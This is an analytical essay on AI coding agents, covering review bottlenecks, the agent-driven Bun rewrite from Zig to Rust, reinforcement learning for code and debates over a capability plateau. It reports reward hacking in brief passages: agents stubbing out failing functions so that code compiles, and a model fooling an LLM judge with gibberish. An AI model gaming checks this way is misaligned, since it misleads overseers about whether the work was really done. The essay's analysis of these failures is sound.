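Their figures on later faults also show no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, and a company that checks its code less closely may take longer to notice them. The share of pull requests that reviewers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers consider this a small change, but it means the unmerged share rose by two-thirds.

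A fast merge is not evidence of good code where review is optional. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

How a project sets up its agents may also affect code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared open projects by how developed their stored configuration for AI tools was. Projects with more developed configuration tended to lose less quality after adopting agents, on measures such as code complexity and duplication. This suggests that what looks like a model's weakness may partly be an organisation's failure to tell it how the project works. But better-run projects may also be more likely to write good instructions, and the study's design cannot show that the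 instructions caused the difference.

A firm could test whether the quality of AI-written code or its own organisation is limiting output by giving the same reviewers AI-written and expert-written changes of similar size and purpose, without naming the author. It would record waiting time, reading time and corrections separately, then count faults and the cost of later changes over the following year. If AI-written changes needed no more correction than the experts' but still waited just as long, the organisation would be the constraint. The firm could also give randomly chosen teams more reviewers. If those teams then finished much more software, review capacity had been limiting them.

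METR's blind review comes closest to the first of these tests, and its maintainers found the AI code weaker than the human code. They judged patches outside their projects' normal queues, so a shortage of reviewers cannot explain why they rejected more of the AI patches. The models were from 2025, however. Given the review's results and Chen and Stratton's figures on revisions, weak code is probably part of the bottleneck. Based on He and colleagues' figures, a shortage of reviewers probably is too. Better models would reduce the corrections, but a queue could remain as long as firms required a person to approve every change.

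### Half a million lines in 11 days

The strongest single case of agents doing work on an expert scale is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Tests and other agents did much of the checking. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory-handling mistakes. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation.

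Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 hours in total, to translate the program from Zig to Rust. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448, with up to about 64 running at a time. For each file, one agent did the translation, and two others, which saw only the resulting changes, looked for reasons they were wrong.

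According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished this draft in about two days, but none of it worked. Sumner counts about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed before turning to the failing tests. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it. He says nobody skipped or deleted a test. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

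An existing program and a very large test suite made this possible. The old code specified in detail what the new code should do. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. Willison also points out that they didn't depend on the program's own language. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner kept the old structure, so the agents did not have to design a new one.

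The job also consisted of many separate files rather than one long task. An average file had about 370 lines and came with its own model answer, so a mistake in one file did not necessarily affect the next. The job therefore does not show that an agent has a time horizon of 6,000 hours. Agents failed most of their attempts at large programs in SWE-Marathon, where each attempt lasted hours rather than days and no expert corrected the process.

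Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and changing their instructions. When he wanted all the code to compile, the agents began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He also made the decisions that would have been hardest to test, such as whether to translate everything at once.

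The tests did not catch everything. By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation introduced, or about one per 28,000 lines of the original, and the team had fixed them all. One came from a check that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust leaves it out of the released version. That code also updated a list of files, so a development tool broke in the released version but still worked in the test version. An expert in both languages would know the difference but could easily miss it in a million new lines.

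Other people soon found more serious problems. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarizes a report, made within days of the merge, that a function could leave the program pointing to memory it no longer owned. This should be impossible in code that Rust treats as safe, as this code was. That week, Bun's developers added a tool to look for such errors and fixed several (kt3k, 2026). In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still in sections marked unsafe, where programmers have to guarantee some of the safety themselves.

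Reports from production have been favourable. Prisma, a software company, put the new version into its hosting service and found that it behaved better than the stable release Prisma had been testing. Its engineers also found the code easier to contribute to, but they warned that people still had to audit the unsafe code and review the translation. Sumner says Claude Code has used the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

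According to its release notes, Bun 1.4, the first full version in Rust, fixes over 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to replace. These figures cover all changes since version 1.3, so the translation to Rust accounts for only part of the improvement.

This is good evidence that agents can produce a large, useful system when an expert directs them and a computer can check the result. A few months of use cannot show how easy the code will be to change in several years. The task also had such an exact specification that it provides little evidence of how agents would handle a vague one.

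### The laboratories' own accounts

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and they publish figures that outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports, from a study of Claude Code sessions, that Claude is handling increasingly complex and valuable tasks.

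A high share of AI-written code does not mean an equally large gain in output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored reached about 90%, while each developer opened about twice as many pull requests as before. The share also does not measure how much people had to specify, check or correct. O'Reilly cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, who said that writing code rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, review and security now did.

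OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's AI tools generate inside the company each week. That measures how much text the agent writes, including text that nobody keeps. More usefully, OpenAI has also disclosed that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so success often meant that a person and an agent had finished the task together. Judging how close this is to expert work would also require knowing how long people spent on each intervention, since a senior engineer might also need a short answer to a reasonable question.

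## What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

Coding models still write one token at a time, but they are no longer trained only to predict text. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as now a standard stage in training coding agents. After this stage, a token's probability depends both on what people tend to write and on whether similar attempts passed their tests during training.

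### One round of training on code

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a released model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model works as a coding agent. It receives a real software project and a request for a change, and makes eight separate attempts.

When an attempt ends, a program tests the requested behaviour with tests the model never sees, and checks that everything that worked before still works. The reward R is the share of the tests of requested behaviour that pass, or zero if the attempt broke anything. For example, an attempt that passes 3 of 12 tests and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature scores 0.

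The algorithm then compares the attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its distance from the average reward, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

In its simplest form, the policy gradient uses these advantages to change the model's parameters θ:

θ(new) = θ + η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ ln p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the task, yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and η sets the size of the change. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ ln p(yᵢ | x) makes attempt i more likely. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Mehta and colleagues used a variant that limits the size of each update.

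Suppose a model solves a task 25% of the time, and two of its eight attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. In a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of success, one update with a learning rate of 1 raises the success rate from 25% to 34%. If later rounds go as expected, the eighth update raises it above 90%. A real model needs far more updates because it has to learn from thousands of tasks at once.

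If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With pass-or-fail grading, this happens 66% of the time on a task that the model solves in 5% of attempts. Partial credit helps because failed attempts can still get different scores, but the model still learns nothing if no attempt makes any progress.

### Learning from execution

Hansson argued that models write mediocre code because they learned from mediocre public code. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it is often hard to demonstrate the right path to a solution but easy to check the result. The model can try its own approaches and be graded by running its code, so nobody needs to have written a good solution first.

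Reinforcement learning also helps with faults that most public code shares, which a model trained only to predict tends to reproduce. If a test exposes such a fault, attempts without it score higher, and training makes them more common. Karpathy, who dislikes the method, acknowledged in his 2025 interview with Patel that a model trained this way can find solutions a human might never come up with.

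This refutes the claim that a model can't write better code than it has read, at least for qualities that a program can test. But experts wrote the 1,700 tasks and decided what to check. Reinforcement learning can replace the lessons that Hansson saw in private corporate code only if someone builds tasks in which bad trade-offs lower the score.

Mehta and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of this training raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing projects, from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are much longer than any in the training, the model went from one success in 20 tasks to five. Each score comes from a single run, and the SWE-Marathon gain could be chance, but the improvement across all the benchmarks was statistically significant.

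Most of the earlier failed attempts on DeepSWE came close to passing. The median one passed 86% of the tests of the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed them all.

The trained model also checked its work better in the examples the researchers read. Poor checking was the most common weakness in the original SWE-Marathon study. One SWE-Marathon task asked for a program to decompress files but provided no existing program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor to create test files, then checked whether its decompressor recovered the originals. The researchers focused on tasks that only the trained model had solved, so these examples don't show how often it checks its work this well.

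### New ability or greater reliability

Mehta and colleagues concluded that the original model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned to finish the job. Yue, Chen and colleagues had made a more general version of this claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using one attempt to measure reliability and up to hundreds of attempts to test whether a model could find a correct answer at all.

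The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on hard maths problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

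Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Results for code were similar. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before this training and 20 after, including 19 it had already solved before.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while shrinking the range of problems it can solve, because training can make rare solutions even rarer. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its success rate falls to 0.01%, that chance drops to 2.5%. Yue and colleagues suggest that attempts unlike anything the model learned in pretraining usually fail, so the algorithm discourages them and rarely finds new solutions.

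Other work supports this reading. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on even one problem, which can teach a model almost no new knowledge, significantly improved its performance in maths. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The study also found that longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, but that much more of the gain came from better formatting.

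Some researchers think prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, as an early example of this claim. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the average hid this gain because the model lost the ability to solve other problems. Still, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

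Studies of the models' internals have also produced mixed evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 reasoning-related internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end. These findings could both be right, since the two studies looked for different things.

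The case that reinforcement learning adds new ability is stronger for agents. Yue and colleagues tested models that answer without feedback, and suggested that agents might differ. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from April, still described trained models as largely confined to what the original models could do. But the same month, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reported that training expanded what agents could do on tasks that combine several uses of a tool. In November, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents kept their advantage over the original models even with many attempts.

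The main improvement was in recovering from errors. Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in the same situations partway through programming tasks. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of these situations. When the researchers had just inserted a mistake, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time and went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the models had few turns left to recover.

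*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two readings. If a solution takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it has about a 0.4% chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model solves the problem on 36% of first attempts. It has learned no new kind of step but can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, so whether it has gained a new ability depends largely on how the term is defined.

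Reinforcement learning matters a great deal for expert code even if it only makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. A junior developer sometimes writes an excellent solution, but an expert does so regularly. If models already write expert solutions occasionally, they mostly need to do so more consistently to reach expert level.

The modest reading also implies a ceiling, since training can't make a model regularly produce a solution it never produces at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that preserving rare successes be a separate goal from making common ones reliable and from discovering new ones. Repeated attempts and automatic search can also exploit rare successes. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model was still far from succeeding regularly. It scored 28.3% on new problems, and most of that gain had come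 in the first 150 steps.

### One grade for a long task

Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible", although he thought the imitation that came before it was much worse. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. The algorithm makes every token in those three more likely, including any wrong turns on the way to it. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the work and decide which parts had helped.

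The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. In SWE-Marathon, models wrote an average of about 136,000 tokens per attempt, and a pass-or-fail grade would add at most one bit of information about all those tokens.

Comparing attempts removes some of this noise. If a useless detour is as common in failures as in successes, its positive and negative advantages cancel out on average. If a model runs its tests before it finishes in 80% of successful attempts but only 40% of failed ones, training will strengthen that habit. But the averaging requires many attempts, and each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute.

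Zhu and colleagues' results partly support Karpathy. As their model trained on programming tasks, its reward for whole tasks rose while the average quality of its individual steps declined slightly, so it was learning to complete tasks without learning to avoid mistakes along the way. But training cut the median number of steps Mehta and colleagues' much larger model needed per DeepSWE task from 150 to 98, so a single final grade evidently doesn't always produce wasteful agents.

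Grading each step would give the model more to learn from, but Karpathy pointed out that it is hard to automatically assign credit for a partial solution. Zhu and colleagues found that grading each step helped in a simple grid game, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. On tool-use tasks, where no such calculation was available, methods that try to credit individual steps did no better than a single final grade when agents had few turns.

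Companies have tried using another language model to judge the answers. Karpathy described a case in which the model in training suddenly appeared to solve every maths problem perfectly. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had not been trained on and gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the model may then find another that earns full marks. Karpathy expected training methods to need three to five more major changes.

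### What each gain costs

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimates that a model gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information from reinforcement learning as from next-token prediction with the same amount of computing.

Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, to estimate how much compute it takes to improve a model. On AIME, a difficult maths contest, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the finished model reason for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. This gain was nearly twice as large, so reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match it. The chart for o3 fits this estimate: its score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

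The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because companies had used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that reinforcement learning already cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps from cheap scaling. He estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

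High reliability could take an especially large amount of compute. Ord thinks the straight lines on these charts are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. If that curve is logistic, going from 80% to about 98% would take another 10,000-fold increase in compute.

These estimates come mostly from one company's results on one maths contest, and the million-fold figure combines several rough estimates. The estimates also describe the effect of doing more of the same kind of training. Better tasks or grading could produce larger gains from the same compute. Mehta and colleagues improved their model with 1,700 tasks and 64 processors, but a small first run on new tasks may benefit from the early gains that Ord describes, which take little compute.

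### Work that a program cannot grade

Even efficient training improves only what the reward measures. In Mehta and colleagues' training, a clear design and a tangled one earned the same reward if both passed the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, calls reward design a central challenge, even though software offers test results, execution records and other automatic measures. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code when told to, so its less tidy default may be due more to a lack of reward for tidiness than to a lack of ability.

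Training a model on tasks that a program can check might also improve its performance on tasks that a program can't check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained separate copies on 5,000 prompts each. One copy learned from maths problems with checkable answers. Another learned from open-ended conversations graded by a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

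| | Original model | Trained on maths with a checker | Trained on conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on maths problems improved both code and conversation, even though the problems included almost no programming. But the conversation score was still less than half the reward model's. More training on problems with checkable answers didn't help much. Another model, trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3%.

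The transfer in this experiment was therefore partial. Training with a reward model can transfer more. The model trained on conversation gained nearly as much in maths and code as the one trained on maths. But over a long training run, a reward model may be as easy to fool as the judge that rewarded "dhdhdhdh". *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained to write without a reliable way to check quality tend to produce fluent but poor text, and tries to solve this with a learned reward that recognises expert writing. A similar reward for software design would need examples of good judgement from experienced engineers, so the shortage Hansson described would partly return.

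Yin and colleagues used small models and had an AI judge score conversation, so their results may not carry over to software design. To test this for code, researchers could train a model with test results as the only reward, then ask maintainers to compare passing patches from the trained and original models without knowing which model wrote each. If the maintainers preferred the design of the trained model's patches, training on checkable work would have improved judgement that the tests didn't reward.

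## Whether overall progress is slowing

Reinforcement learning gave AI companies a second way to improve their models at about the time that larger pretraining runs seemed to be losing their effect. If overall progress were now levelling off, progress in code would very probably level off too.

### Earlier reports of a plateau

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, December 2023) presents a debate between an imaginary sceptic and believer. The sceptic thought scores were already levelling off, because Google's Gemini Ultra had used almost five times GPT-4's estimated compute and did about equally well on standard tests. He expected high-quality text to run out within a year, and said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying ability. The believer answered that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's methods. He also expected reinforcement learning to become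 practical once a model got the right answer in one of a hundred attempts, since training could raise that to ten and then to ninety.

No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. The top score then kept rising without any new theory of intelligence, as more companies learned to train models of GPT-4's size and then to add reinforcement learning.

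In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI scores it at 137.6, two points above the trend for models without reasoning training but five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The reports were therefore right that pretraining alone had become a slower way to improve models, but people who took them to mean that AI progress in general was slowing were wrong, because o1 had already shown that reasoning training was a faster way.

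GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. It scored 150.0, almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models. This is only weak evidence that progress stayed on trend, since GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line. GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-4, but it may have felt like a small step because o3-pro had reached 147.5 two months earlier, so users who had kept up with each release gained only 2.5 points. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155 four months after GPT-5 came out.

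### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so no single test covers the whole period since GPT-4. The index links them with a technique from education that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that the model's expected score is

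score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program then estimates all these values together from the known results. It gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should therefore score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

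Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. On a given benchmark, a fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor. When failures are already rare, the same gain divides the failure rate by about that factor. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 11 points on a benchmark where scores rise as quickly with points as on ARC-AGI, and about 29 where they rise as slowly as on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, those gains would take about nine months and two years, respectively. This assumes that the formula still holds close to 100%, where faulty questions make it hard to check.

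The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The pace since September 2024 has been 14 points a year (about 15 by an earlier estimate), compared with six a year for models without reasoning training. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures.

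Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's September projection for that week was about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the result was at the top of the interval. The index rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 points in the next 15 months. However, the two gains are equal only by the index's own rules, and Lewis would object that no such scale can show they are the same amount of improvement.

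Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked how well each predicted the following months, then repeated this with more data. On three of four measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of maths tests), the best fit was two straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well. The test was better suited to finding acceleration, because none of the eight curves was S-shaped and only those that allowed a break could have shown a slowdown.

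The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. The data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures consist mostly of maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The speed-up may be smaller elsewhere, including in the parts of expert programming that tests don't measure.

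### Two benchmarks that went from almost nothing to almost everything

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to pass, and the 2025 model would have solved corrected versions of them as often as the rest, its score would have been about 9%, so the corrections account for little of the rise.

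ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that had memory features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that runs the model and manages what it remembers. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier results, but it is still a very large gain in six months.

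These results count against the prediction that models would stall on new kinds of problem, but neither benchmark can provide much more evidence about the next few years. Tier 4 scores have no room left to rise, and ARC-AGI-3 scores now depend heavily on the harness.

Mathematicians have begun to use the models on open problems. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, it is hard to reconcile with a general plateau, though this is again a subject where a program can check the work.

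### Better scores, lower prices and ordinary work

Someone who uses models for everyday tasks may see much less progress than the index shows. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and that the difference shows up on long or difficult tasks. Models have little room left to improve on easy tasks, as on a benchmark where scores are already near the maximum.

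Some of the gain has also come as lower prices. GPT-6 Astra only matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index from the ratings company Artificial Analysis (2026), but at about 40% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the November version of Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. The comparison is imperfect because Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. A chart of only the best scores doesn't show this kind of progress, which matters for agents because a cheaper model can make more attempts and run more checks.

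Results on code are mixed. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and its predecessor 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led its benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields while doing badly at software engineering, which suggests that a company's models can improve overall without improving at programming.

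Tests on real work have been the least favourable. In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong's later test included the two models at the top of the index, and both also fell short of the standard for employees. Models also struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game that Epoch AI turned into a benchmark, as Sutton would have predicted. But in six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

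The main evidence for a slowdown is a set of success rates on OpenAI researchers' tasks from January to July, which the company published in September 2026. Naam read the rates as flat, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes them as generally increasing across several levels of difficulty. OpenAI's next update supports the view that they increased, since it shows success on long tasks rising between March and October.

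Naam's current argument is narrower and stronger. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Estimates based on the index and METR's trend are now 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's, well above the roughly tenfold gap that METR had expected. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay progress on real work, by 20 months if task lengths double every four months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. However, four months is a short period, and researchers tend to give better agents harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

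### Why a straight trend can precede a plateau

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. A common alternative is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when y reaches half the ceiling. Well before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so y is almost exactly L · e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. The growth rate is r(1 − y/L), so it has fallen by only 1% when y is at 1% of the ceiling and by 10% when y is at 10%.

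Suppose that agents can never get past tasks of 167 hours, a working month, and that their time horizons doubled every four months when they were short. At 16 hours, the doubling time would be about 4.4 months. METR's measurements range from about three and a half months to more than five, so nobody could tell this curve from an exponential. Thirteen months later, the horizon would be 84 hours instead of the 151 that the exponential predicts, and only then would the difference be plain. The trend so far is equally compatible with a ceiling of a month, a ceiling of a year, or no ceiling.

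A long trend can also consist of several S-shaped curves, each starting as the last one flattens. Pretraining and reasoning look like two of these. If so, growth continues as long as someone finds the next method in time, and the chart cannot show whether anyone will. The inputs that have sustained growth so far are a better guide to when it might slow.

### What sustains the growth

Bogaart and colleagues report that companies add about 2.5 times as much new AI computing capacity each year as the year before. If companies instead kept adding capacity at the latest year's rate, total capacity would grow more slowly each year, even without budget cuts: by about 92% in the first year, 48% in the second and 32% in the third.

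Spending will probably force such a change eventually. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies plan to invest 77% more than the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly 6% of current annual world output. Investors might accept that if AI were doing a large share of the world's work by then, but probably not otherwise. Patel's believer similarly estimated in 2023 that companies could use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before the cost reached 1% of world output.

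Electricity sets a more immediate limit on single sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A data centre ten times as large would need the output of nine or ten big nuclear reactors. Companies can spread their computers over many sites, but each site still needs power stations and grid connections, which take years to build.

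Patel's sceptic argued mainly from a shortage of training text. Under a common rule, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text. The sceptic extrapolated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist. Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage, as the believer had expected, though much less for design and judgement.

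Pretraining has continued to improve, at least at OpenAI. In November the company published the perplexity of its base models over time, and Zvi reports that it showed improvement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI proposed that other companies publish the same figure. This would help detect a slowdown early, because perplexity measures pretraining before reinforcement learning can make up for any weakness. But lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a more capable model, as the comparison with human predictors showed.

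The last input is AI's own work on AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents produce more than three times as much research as its human researchers. If progress depended only on research output, and agents' output were as valuable as people's, OpenAI should be moving about four times as fast. But its models' scores rose at between 14 and 15 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to GPT-6 Astra in September, the same pace as before. Agents may be doing the less important work, a shortage of computers may be delaying experiments, or the effect may only appear in later models.

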